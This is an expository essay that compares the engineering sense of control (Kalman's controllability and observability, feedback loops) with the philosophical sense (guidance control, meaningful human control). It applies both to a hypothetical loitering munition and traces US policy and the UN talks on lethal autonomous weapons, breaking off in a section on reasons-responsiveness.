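# Engineering control and moral control over lethal weapons

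## What engineers and moral philosophers mean by control

Engineers and moral philosophers both use "control" as a technical term, but they seldom read each other's work. Engineers call a system controlled when they can observe its condition, steer it and correct it by feedback. Moral philosophers say that a person is in control when she knows what she is doing and would act otherwise if there were strong reason to. Both senses are relevant to the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adopts a definition from Altmann and colleagues, in which these weapons, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many states hold that humans must stay in control of such weapons. An engineer can test whether a weapon is controlled in the engineering sense, but whether the result bears on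 what these states want depends on how far the two senses overlap.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive at. A hypothetical case with made-up numbers illustrates both meanings of control. Suppose one of these munitions searches a 5 km by 5 km area for armoured vehicles for up to 30 minutes. Its operator watches the video and can abort. Its final dive lasts 8 seconds.

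### State, feedback and reference value

A thermostat illustrates the terms engineers use for control. The plant is the thing to be controlled, here a heated room. The input is whatever the controller can change, here the heater's power. The output is whatever it can measure, here the thermometer reading. The state is the smallest set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines how the room will behave. In a crude model, the state is just the air temperature. A better model adds the temperature of the walls, which the thermometer doesn't measure. How the room reached its current state makes no difference to what it does next. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) traces this idea to Newton's mechanics, where present positions, momenta and forces determine the motion, regardless of earlier history.

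The number on the dial, say 20°C, is the reference value, or setpoint. The error is the reference value minus the measured output.

Now suppose that the room loses, each hour, a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the temperature outdoors. With 10°C outside, a room at 20°C loses 1 degree an hour, and a heater on a timer that adds 1 degree an hour keeps it there. This is open-loop control: no measurement of the output enters into the choice of input. Overnight the outdoor temperature drops to 0°C. The timer goes on adding its 1 degree an hour, and the room sinks towards 10°C, where loss and gain balance again. A closed-loop controller uses the error. Let it add half a degree an hour for every degree of error, on top of the original 1. The same cold night then leaves the room at about 18.3°C. (The remaining 1.7 degrees are a known weakness of so simple a rule. Engineers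 remove them by making the heater respond also to the error accumulated over time.)

IEEE, the engineers' professional body, describes this loop as the basic unit of cybernetics. The loop monitors the output, compares it with the setpoint, and adjusts the input to reduce the discrepancy. Feedback that suppresses deviations is negative feedback. If the thermostat is wired backwards, so that a cold room turns the heater down, the feedback is positive and the deviation grows. In either case, a person outside the loop
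 set the target of 20°C.

Machines of this kind are much older than the theory. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes James Watt's governor, which worked a valve to hold a steam engine to its speed, and the anti-aircraft predictor, which extrapolated an aeroplane's path within the known limits of how sharply it could turn. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on such a predictor during the Second World War. After the war, in *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) put control and communication in animals and machines under a single name. He coined the word from the Greek for steersman, in a sentence of his introduction quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011). In a longer extract, in documenta's *cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine*, he credits James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote on governors in 1868, with the first significant paper on feedback. The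 psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote the field's standard introduction in 1956 and is best known for his law of requisite variety, which concerns how many different responses a regulator needs.

### Controllability and observability

Much of this early work was about designing a good controller. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, asked whether any controller could succeed in the first place, given a plant that nobody can alter, and how much information it would need. He modeled his approach on Claude Shannon's theory of information, which sets limits on communication that hold for any equipment. For linear systems, his answer was a pair of properties.

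A system is controllable if some admissible input can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. Gilbert (1963) quotes Kalman's definition in roughly this form. In the 1960 paper itself, Kalman calls a state controllable if some input brings it to zero in finite time, where zero stands for whatever condition the designer wants, and he calls the plant completely controllable if every state is controllable. The two definitions are not always equivalent. A system whose state drops to zero by itself after one step is controllable in the 1960 sense even if its input is disconnected, but it can never be steered to a non-zero state. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, therefore gave the ability to get from zero to a given state its own name, reachability. He noted that the difference disappears for linear systems that move in steps whenever the matrix that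 carries one state to the next has a non-zero determinant.

A system is observable if one can work out its state from its outputs and known inputs over a finite time. According to Gilbert, an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that no measurement of the available outputs can detect.

Both properties have a test that needs only arithmetic. Write the system in steps, with x for the state, u for the input and y for the output:

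x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here A describes how the state moves by itself, B how the input pushes it, and C what the sensors pick up. (Kalman writes F, G and H; A, B and C are now more usual.) Let the state consist of n numbers. After n steps the system is at

x(n) = Aⁿx(0) + Aⁿ⁻¹B u(0) + … + AB u(n−2) + B u(n−1)

The first term is where the system would have drifted with no input. Everything the controller can add is a combination of the columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B. If these columns span all n dimensions, some choice of inputs will make up the difference between the drift and any destination whatever. If they do not, part of the state space is out of reach, and waiting longer does not help, because by a theorem of linear algebra (Cayley–Hamilton) the columns from later steps are combinations of those already on the list. So the system is controllable, in the any-state-to-any-state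 sense, exactly when

rank [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

where the rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are independent of one another.

Observability works the same way in reverse. Subtract the effect of the known inputs, and successive readings give C x(0), CA x(0), CA² x(0) and so on. These are equations for the unknown starting state, and they have a single solution exactly when the stacked matrix has full rank:

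rank [C; CA; …; CAⁿ⁻¹] = n

For the munition, we model only sideways motion relative to the line to its aim point. The state is the sideways position p, in metres, and the sideways velocity v, in metres per second. Time runs in steps of one second, and the input u is the change in sideways velocity that the fins produce during a step. Position grows by v at each step and velocity by u, so A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B = [0; 1]. A camera measures only position, so C = [1, 0].

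Multiplying out, AB = [1; 1], and the controllability matrix is [[0, 1], [1, 1]]. Its determinant is −1, so its rank is 2. For observability CA = [1, 1], which gives [[1, 0], [1, 1]], with determinant 1 and again rank 2. The state has two numbers, so the munition passes both tests. (The determinant of A is 1, so controllability and reachability coincide here.)

A munition that is 12 m to the right of its line and drifting left at 1 m/s has p = 12 and v = −1. An input of −10, followed by one of +11, takes the state from (12, −1) through (11, −11) to (0, 0) in two seconds. Both inputs come from the feedback rule u = −(p + 2v), which is applied to the current state at each step. Kalman proved that the fastest controller for a controllable system of this type always uses feedback. He derived this from the requirement that every state reach zero in the fewest steps, rather than assuming it.

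Feedback corrects for disturbances such as wind. Suppose a gust pushes the munition 3 m to the right during the first second. A controller that plays back the inputs −10 and +11 from memory leaves it permanently 3 m off the line. The feedback rule gives +8 instead of +11, then +3, and the munition is on its line one second late. The rule requires the velocity, which the camera does not measure but which can be calculated because the system is observable. On the undisturbed flight, two readings, 12 and then 11, give a velocity of −1 over the first second, and adding the known input of −10 gives a present velocity of −11. If the only sensor measured velocity, C and CA would both be [0, 1]. The rank would fall to 1, and no record of velocities, however long, would be enough to determine the munition's position.

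### What passing the tests leaves open

The rank test does not limit the size of the inputs, but real fins do. Kalman showed that a plant like this one, in which both eigenvalues of A are 1 (eigenvalues are the factors by which A scales vectors whose direction it preserves), remains controllable from every state when inputs are limited. Control then takes longer, and his result guarantees only that it takes a finite time, not that it is complete before this 8-second dive ends in impact. If the fins can change the sideways velocity by at most 5 m/s each second, the munition can shift its line by at most 80 m in eight steps and finish without sideways drift.

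A system can also look controlled from outside while part of it is not. Kalman's example in the 1960 paper is a pair of identical components driven by one input. Two identical rooms on one heating circuit behave the same way. The heater can bring their average temperature to whatever value the owner likes, but it has no effect on the difference between them. An engineer who measured only the sum of the two temperatures would find that a model with a single room fitted her data perfectly. Kalman later described an electrical network containing a coil and a capacitor that, if it starts from rest, behaves at its terminals like a plain resistor. His general theorem is that the responses of a linear system at rest identify the part that is both controllable and observable, "and this part alone". An engineer who tests a weapon only by feeding it inputs and recording outputs likewise cannot identify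 its other parts.

A less mathematical limit is that the engineer chooses what the state includes. The munition's state has two numbers, and neither represents who is in the vehicle below. If the seeker, which picks the aim point, has picked a school bus, the same rule brings the munition to the bus, and both ranks are still 2.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of checking, both of which this case needs. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. If the specification requires the munition to land within 1 m of its aim point in 95 dives out of 100, in winds of up to 10 m/s, engineers can verify this by measuring enough dives on a test range. Validation checks that the specification and the system serve the real purpose. Suppose the seeker must recognise 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles in a library of test images, and it does. If the library has no pictures of armoured ambulances,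 the seeker has passed verification, but validation has hardly begun, because the test doesn't show how the seeker responds to them. Validation is harder because somebody has to say what the purpose was, and the specification, which would normally settle that, is itself being checked.

### Control as a condition of responsibility

Moral philosophers use "control" to explain when a person is responsible for what happens, in the sense that it is fair to blame or praise her for it or to ask her to answer for it. They usually set two conditions for responsibility. The control condition is that what happened was, in the relevant way, up to her. The knowledge condition (also "epistemic condition") is that she knew, or at least ought to have known, what she was doing and what might come of it. The pairing goes back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they do under compulsion or in ignorance.

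Either condition can fail for the munition's operator. In one case, she sees a red cross on the vehicle and presses abort, but she can't stop the attack because an enemy jammer has cut the link. In another, the link works, but the video is too coarse to show the red cross, so she doesn't know she should abort. The second case is less clear-cut, because ignorance excuses only people who are not to blame for it. If she could have zoomed in but didn't bother, most people would still hold her responsible.

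Moral control resembles controllability and observability, but the resemblance is easy to overrate. Controllability is about what an input can bring about. Philosophers require something more for control, and most of the modern discussion is about what that should be. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Hobbes and Hume required only that the action come from the agent's own desires and intentions, without outside compulsion. But a person with a severe mental disorder may also act on her own desires, and bring about exactly what she intends, without being responsible for it. More recent philosophers in the same tradition therefore also require a capacity for rational control over one's actions. The best-known version is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's "guidance control", which requires some responsiveness to reasons.

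All of these philosophers are compatibilists, who think that a person can be responsible for an action even if it has a complete causal explanation. Incompatibilists deny this. Some of them, the libertarians, think that humans have a special power to escape such causes, while others conclude that nobody is ever responsible for anything. The dispute affects what one can say about weapons. If responsibility depended on a power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might seem to end responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that compatibilists are not committed to responsibility depending on such a power. Compatibilists can therefore allow that people remain responsible under some ways of delegating a decision to a machine but not others, and try to find out which ways those are.

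### "Meaningful human control"

The same idea entered politics as "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven credit the principle to Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do. They word it as the principle that humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of, and so morally responsible for, the relevant decisions about lethal military operations. They read it as combining three objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that robots of the near future will not be able to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between combatants and civilians. The second is that it is wrong in principle to leave the life or death of a human being to a machine, however good the machine is. The third is that when such a weapon kills the wrong people, it may be hard or impossible to hold anyone responsible, a problem known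 as the responsibility gap.

These complaints are quite different, since a perfect target recogniser would answer the first but not the second. The phrase "meaningful human control" covered all three, which made it useful in diplomacy, and it spread. Denmark said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and Croatia suggested a ban on weapons that operate without it.

"Meaningful human control" appealed to people partly because of the phrases it replaced. Diplomats and officers had talked of keeping a human "in the loop", an engineering term, or of preserving human "judgment". Kerstin Vignard, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, thought the first ambiguous and the second rather passive. "Meaningful" at least emphasized the quality of the control. But nobody had a detailed theory of what the word meant, so lawyers could not derive rules from it and engineers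 could not derive design requirements.

There was more agreement about what it excluded. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that a human in the loop may be present, awake and able to act and still fall short, because the part of the process she can influence is not the part that matters most morally. The munition's operator can abort a dive, but she may have had no say in where the 5 km box went or in the seeker's confidence threshold for classifying a shape as an armoured vehicle, and those choices may have had more effect on who dies. She may also have too little information or too few options. The stock example, from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, is a person whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. She falls short even though she is in the loop and the attack cannot happen unless she presses the button.

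It is also not enough for the operator to act intentionally and make a real difference to the outcome. Stress or exhaustion may leave her unable to respond as the situation requires, or she may not understand what the machine can and cannot do. If she wrongly believes that the seeker can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, she will allow dives that she would otherwise have aborted.

The law draws a similar distinction. Some forms of liability, such as strict liability, require little more than a causal link between a person and a harm, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state could pass a rule making the operator responsible for whatever the munition hits, but the rule would not give her control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that if she lacked those four things, such a rule might be unfair to her and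 hard to enforce in court.

People disagreed from early on about how to do better. One proposal that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss is that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough if commanders plan the attack properly and choose suitable means. The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and others instead insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack. The munition doesn't fit neatly under either view. Someone plans the box and approves the launch perhaps half an hour before impact. The operator's chance to abort comes near the end, and she exercises it mostly by not intervening. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own proposal starts from guidance control and has two requirements, which they call tracking and tracing.

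### Two words to watch

"Tracking" is the first of two terms that engineers and moral philosophers use differently. To an engineer, a system tracks when its output follows a moving reference value. A munition tracks a truck if its line of flight stays on the truck as the truck turns. To the philosophers, a system tracks certain facts or reasons when its behaviour varies with them. A munition that tracked in this sense would not have dived if the vehicle had been an ambulance, or if its crew had been climbing out with their hands up. A munition can follow a truck to within a metre and still fail completely to respond to such facts. In a test report, "excellent tracking" nearly always has the engineering meaning.

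"Control theory" usually refers to the engineering discipline that grew from the work of Wiener, Kalman and others. In writing on moral responsibility, it sometimes refers to Fischer and Ravizza's account, which involves no plant, sensors or error signal.

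## Control as a tested property of the weapon and its operators

Many engineers would treat control over the munition much as they treat the strength of a wing. Someone specifies how much is required, a test team measures it, and an authority certifies the result. To certify a system is to state, on recorded evidence, that it meets a stated criterion under stated conditions. If someone thinks the specification omits something important about control, they can name it, and the engineers will add it and test for it too.

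The main attraction of this view is that a tested claim can turn out to be false. If a defence ministry says its operators have meaningful control of the munition and a campaign group says they don't, the dispute can last for years because neither has said what would settle it. Suppose the ministry instead claims that its operators, watching video from a test range, abort at least 98 of every 100 dives at ambulances. The campaign group can then ask to see the recordings. If the true figure is 60, the recordings will show that the ministry was wrong and by how much.

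Testers also have far more time than operators. The dive lasts 8 seconds, and the operator sees it once, perhaps at the end of a long shift. A test team can watch the same dive fifty times. If the team finds a fault, the manufacturer can correct it in every munition of that type, whereas an operator's good decision protects only the people under one munition.

This view covers the operators as well as the weapon. Aviation regulators certify an airliner's design, but they also license its pilots, and for large aircraft they require a separate qualification for the type and regular checks. An army could test the munition's operators in the same way. Few passengers would feel safer if the regulator replaced all these requirements with a promise that the pilot would be in meaningful control.

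### Leveson's four conditions

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) lists four conditions for control, taken from Ashby, that an army could test. A controller must have a goal, be able to act on the process it controls, have a model of that process, and be able to find out what state the process is in. Leveson calls the last of these the observability condition. She applies the conditions to people and organisations as well as machines, so with the munition they must hold for the autopilot that moves the fins, the operator, and the commander who draws the box.

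The autopilot's goal is to keep the munition on the line to its aim point, while the operator's goal is that no munition dives at anything except an armoured vehicle her side may lawfully attack. Leveson writes safety goals like hers as constraints, things the system must never do, and then asks which controller is responsible for enforcing each one. Sometimes none is. If the army has never told the operator whether she may abort when she suspects the vehicle is an ambulance or must first be sure, the goal condition fails for her, however clear the autopilot's goal is.

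The autopilot steers the munition with fins, which can change its sideways velocity by at most 5 m/s each second. The operator can abort the attack using a button and a radio link. A test team can jam the link and count how many abort commands still arrive. The commander chooses where and when to use the munition, but can do little after launch.

The autopilot's model is the pair of matrices A and B from the sideways-motion example. The operator's model is what she believes the seeker can tell apart and what she expects the munition to do next. In Leveson's account, many accidents happen because a controller's model no longer matches the process. Suppose the munition has a search mode and a dive mode, and the operator's screen looks the same in both. She sees an ambulance and moves the box away from the road, as she learned to do during a search. But the munition is already diving, and in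 that mode it ignores the box. Every component has worked as designed, so a test of the seeker would not reveal the problem, but a test with real operators at real screens probably would.

Observability depends on what the sensors detect and what reaches the person who needs it. The autopilot's camera measures position, and the autopilot calculates velocity from those measurements. The operator has video, and a test team can determine how far away and in how much haze she can still make out a red cross.

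These conditions are looser than Kalman's. He called a system controllable only if inputs could take it to any state, while Leveson requires only that the controller be able to affect the state. But her conditions apply to systems that aren't described by matrices, such as a chain of command.

They also catch failures that checking each part separately would miss. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because sensors in the legs gave a brief signal as the legs unfolded. The software registered this as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Leveson uses the case to distinguish reliability from safety, because the spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software each did roughly what their designers expected. Similarly, a munition could have a reliable seeker and a reliable radio without being under anyone's control.

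A munition built to hunt ambulances could satisfy all four conditions, since its controllers would have a goal, the means to pursue it, a good model and a clear view of what was happening. Leveson's scheme addresses this by placing controllers in a hierarchy, where each level constrains the one below. The legislature constrains the ministry, the ministry constrains the commander, and the commander constrains the operator. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed putting some of these constraints into the weapon itself, in software he called an ethical governor. If the legislature has forbidden attacks on ambulances, the munition violates a constraint from above, and the analysis will show at which level enforcement failed. This works where the law is clear and the people at the top want it enforced. But someone has to supply the highest goal, and the analysis provides no way to test whether that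 goal is decent.

### A standard for controllability

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have applied similar ideas to artificial intelligence. Their technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, defines the controllability of an automated AI system as the property that lets a human or other authorised agent intervene in how the system functions. This is a much weaker requirement than Kalman's. A munition that accepts only an abort command after launch would meet it, but would fail Kalman's test because no command can bring the munition to most of its possible states.

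The specification covers how the controller observes the system's state and how the system moves between states. It also covers the transfer of control from one party to another, including the burden it imposes and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer. It sets out ways to verify and validate all this.

For the munition, a designer might list the states as searching, target found, diving and aborted, and write down who or what can cause each change. The change from "target found" to "diving" is the difficult one. If the design gives the operator a say at that point, control has to pass to her after she has spent perhaps twenty minutes looking at empty fields. She needs a few seconds to understand the picture, and the vehicle may drive under some trees in that time. The designer has to decide what the munition does during those seconds and whether silence from the operator counts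 as approval. A contract that requires only that "the operator shall be able to abort" leaves these questions open.

A fair criticism of a framework like this is that it has no pass mark. It sets no limit, for example, on how many seconds of confusion are acceptable in a weapon. The usual reply is that general standards leave such figures to the people who know the application, and a defence ministry could supply them, but the ministry would then be setting the pass mark for its own weapons. ISO issues technical specifications, instead of full international standards, when a subject is still developing or agreement is not yet possible, so this one is best read as an early attempt.

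### Cummings on certification

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the weapons debate has focused too much on the moment of firing. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. She thinks people are more useful earlier, when they decide from test results which weapons are fit for use. People in combat make mistakes because they are tired, frightened or slow to react, so a human decision to fire is poor evidence that the target is the right one. If a machine could identify targets better than people do, requiring a human decision at the last moment would cause avoidable deaths.

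Cummings has often criticised computer vision based on deep learning as brittle, meaning that it can fail badly when a scene differs slightly from those it was trained on. A strict certifier might therefore reject many weapons that a rule about human control would allow as long as someone was sitting at the screen. The certifier might allow the loitering munition to be used against armoured vehicles on open ground in daylight, but forbid its use within a kilometre of a hospital.

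The main objection is that a certificate covers a kind of situation, and a particular attack may differ in ways the tests did not cover. The test library may have included no armoured ambulances, or the enemy may work out what the seeker detects and fix decoys to civilian buses. A person watching the video might notice something odd that no tester had anticipated.

A defender of certification can reply that this too is a claim about performance, which the test team can check by staging odd cases with and without an operator. On this view, the certificate should require an operator if she catches the weapon's errors in those tests, but not merely because her presence is comforting. This reply is strong against anyone who values the operator only for the errors she catches. It is weaker against surprises, because the test team can stage only the cases it has thought of, and how far the results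 apply to untried cases is partly a statistical question. It also does not answer people who object to leaving the decision to kill to a machine, however well it performs.

### Simpson and Müller on failure rates

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reach a similar position from just war theory in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They are responding to Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody can fairly be blamed when one kills the wrong people. Sparrow reasoned that the programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't foresee it, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

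Simpson and Müller point out that people already live with engineered things that sometimes kill. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance, for example to survive any flood except the kind that comes once in several centuries. If such a flood destroys the bridge, nobody may have done anything wrong. But if it falls in ordinary rain, investigators can look for whoever was at fault, such as a builder who used bad steel or an official who set the tolerance too low. Responsibility for weapons could be divided in the same way among those who set the tolerable failure rate, those who build to it and those who use the weapon, with each answering for their own part.

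Simpson and Müller treat how high the rate may be as a question of fairness in distributing risk. An army may not make its own soldiers safer by putting civilians in more danger than they would face if humans did the fighting. Suppose, with invented figures, that crewed attacks on armoured vehicles kill a civilian 4 times in 1,000, and the munition does so 3 times in 1,000. The munition meets this standard, and a death it causes is terrible but need not be anyone's fault. The manufacturer is at fault if it has let the rate slip to 9 in 1,000 and hidden the results. A commander who sends a munition certified for open country into a town is responsible for the consequences.

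The main objection to the comparison with bridges is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it and can usually take another road, while villagers under a loitering munition have no such choice. Simpson and Müller can reply that their standard doesn't rest on consent. Just war theory already permits some attacks that foreseeably endanger civilians who never agreed to the risk, and a weapon that lowers the danger treats them no worse than the permitted alternative does.

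That reply depends a good deal on how one counts. If the munition is so cheap that the army makes 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000, expected civilian deaths rise from 4 to 15, even though the rate per attack falls. The average risk might also fall because the munition is safer for nearly everyone, while it is far more dangerous for farmers whose tractors look like armoured vehicles from above. A regulator could respond by limiting total deaths as well as the rate, and by setting separate limits for groups such as farmers and ambulance crews. Both changes are sensible and are still engineering criteria, but the regulator would be choosing them for reasons of fairness, which cannot be derived from a failure rate.

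### The American directive

States have put several of these criteria into their own rules. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. Sari (2026) still cites the 2023 version. According to the text reproduced with comments in Scharre (2023), the directive applies to design, development, testing and use, and it covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

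Much of the directive consists of engineering requirements. It requires verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic tests that allow for an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Its interface must show trained operators what state it is in and let them switch functions on and off. If the system changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A test team could check nearly all of these requirements on the munition, for example by observing what it does when its allotted time runs out.

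The directive's general requirement is different: commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "control" was left out deliberately. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States imagined an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but presses a button by reflex whenever it recommends a strike. This operator has plenty of control but exercises hardly any judgment. It is also possible to exercise excellent judgment in firing a missile that cannot be steered or recalled.

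People can also exercise judgment long before impact, which fits how the United States classifies weapons. Its statement *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) gives the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if she sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank for itself. The United States has explained that its definitions depend on whether people can rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, however sophisticated its software is.

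The button-presser example is a good argument against equating control with physical command of a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a similar example to show that being in the loop is not enough. But the "appropriate" level of judgment is hard to test because the directive gives no measure of it. An inspector can show that the munition stopped searching after 30 minutes, but would have trouble showing that a commander's judgment fell below the appropriate level.

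### The UN expert group's text

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch tried to agree on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) reads in places like a specification. It would prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself, and test it, including in realistic simulations. The munition would meet these requirements fairly well,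 since it is limited to one type of target, 30 minutes, 25 square kilometres and a single warhead, and has an abort button. The draft would leave its behaviour around ambulances to the testing and to the general duty to obey the law.

The December draft did not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records that observers at an online meeting in January noticed that earlier language on the subject was gone. The July draft restored the four properties in a paragraph that, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), required them in the operation and functioning of the weapons. The July draft also kept the ban on weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit.

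In the group's last week, delegates argued over the four words, and the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) record much of the debate. Pakistan gave the fullest defence. It argued that people have to judge before an attack whether its effects will be lawful, which they can do only if they can anticipate what the weapon will do (predictability) and it then behaves that way consistently (reliability). After an attack, it said, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish who was accountable.

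Russia said it did not understand what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them, though it was willing to work on definitions. The United States said the laws of war contain no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and proposed that states test the weapons' reliability. Türkiye, which objected to the removal of "adequately" before "predictable and reliable", argued that nobody can guarantee that a learning system will be absolutely predictable. An engineer would probably agree with Türkiye. A usable criterion specifies how predictable the weapon must be, and in what conditions.

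"Traceable" caused a different problem. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain told the meeting that the word generally refers to reconstructing an AI system's data, history and decision logic, not to finding an accountable decision-maker. Yet Pakistan and the chair had both defended traceability as a help in holding individuals accountable. Even a perfect record of why a munition's seeker chose a bus might not lead to anyone who understood the seeker and knew that she would have to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing requirement is met only if there is such a person.

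The chair's revised draft of 3 September kept the terms and added an explanation of what they required, according to the United Nations transcript. Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same status as the other three terms, according to the United Nations record of the next session. The group adopted its report by consensus early on 5 September, but the adoption was dated 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

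The adopted text contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It also drops the references to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, among others. In the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria also regretted late changes by a few delegations. In the same transcript, in den Bosch says the report requires control and human judgment, specifies how people exercise them, and requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. He doesn't list the detailed limits. The December wording on those limits had already changed during the talks, and one observer organisation had to ask for the number of engagements to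 stay in.

Pakistan's argument still partly holds after the deletion, because a commander who must understand a munition's anticipated effects needs one that behaves predictably. But the text no longer has a paragraph that names erratic behavior as a defect. Türkiye went further, stating on the last evening, according to a United Nations transcript, that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war.

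The United States is less opposed to engineering criteria than this history suggests. The Pentagon's AI principles, which Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, include "traceable" and "reliable". The United States also asked the group to delete the paragraph on design and development, saying it was unclear what states had to do, although its own directive covers both design and development. One plausible explanation is that under its own rules the department decides whether a weapon meets the criteria, while other governments could cite an international text against it.

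In November 2026, the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reported from a briefing by the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu. The conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

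## Control as responsiveness to reasons

An operator aborts a weapon's dive because she sees a red cross on the vehicle. Another operator aborts the same dive because she sneezes and her hand hits the button. The test log has the same entry for both, and the people in the vehicle are equally safe, but most people would say that only the first operator controlled what happened. Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control tries to explain this difference, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to weapons.

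### Guidance control and regulative control

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two cases about a car to separate two kinds of control. In the first, he wants to turn right, turns the wheel, and the car goes right. He could have gone left instead. In the second, he does the same things, but the steering has a fault he doesn't know about. If he had tried to go any other way, the car would have veered right exactly as it did. He doesn't try, so the fault has no effect on what happens.

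In both cases the driver guides the car, which he would not be doing if he sent it to the right by sneezing. Fischer calls this guidance control. The driver also has the power to make the car go somewhere else only when the steering works, and Fischer calls this power regulative control. Fischer thinks responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

In a similar case from John Locke, a man stays in a room because he wants to, unaware that the door is locked. He stays voluntarily, although he couldn't have left. One might reply that he still had alternatives, since he could have decided to leave and tried the door. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt therefore added a person who monitors the man's brain and will interfere if he shows any inclination to decide otherwise. The man shows none, so nobody interferes, and he decides for his own reasons. Fischer thinks he is responsible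 for that decision even though he couldn't have made a different one. Critics look for some small alternative that remains even here. Fischer answers that a flicker of something different, which might be an accident from the man's own point of view, is too slight to be what makes him responsible.

Fischer and Ravizza therefore test the mechanism that actually produced the decision. By "mechanism" they mean only the way the decision came about, which for the man in the room is ordinary practical reasoning. If the person monitoring him had interfered, a different mechanism would have replaced his reasoning, so that scenario is no evidence of how good his reasoning was. Fischer and Ravizza instead keep the actual mechanism fixed and ask whether different reasons would have led to a different decision. These imagined situations describe a property that the actual mechanism has, just as a glass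 in a padded box is fragile because it would break if it fell without the padding.

More generally, Fischer doesn't want our status as responsible agents to depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature fix events with 100 per cent probability or only 99. He takes no official position on whether determinism would remove the power to do otherwise, and argues that people could be responsible either way.

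Responsibility for an outcome, such as "the ambulance was destroyed", also requires control over that outcome. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) explain in *Responsibility beyond Control* that Fischer and Ravizza divide this control into two parts. The agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism must produce her act, and it must be true that a different act would have led to a different outcome, leaving aside back-up causes that never operated. Suppose an enemy jammer has cut the munition's radio link without the operator's knowledge. She sees the red cross and decides, out of spite, not to press abort. She is responsible for that decision, but she didn't have guidance control over the destruction of the ambulance, because pressing the button would have changed nothing.

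The second part is hard to state exactly. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. No single dose made a difference, yet all three people seem responsible. The same could happen if three officials separately approved a faulty seeker when two approvals were enough. Van de Poel and Sand suggest requiring only that the person's act make a difference in some possible scenario, but they concede that this may be too weak. The operator with the jammed link would apparently meet this requirement too, since the jammer is off in some possible scenario.

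### How responsive is responsive enough?

Nobody responds to every reason, so Fischer and Ravizza set a standard they call moderate reasons-responsiveness. In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) describe its two parts as receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises.

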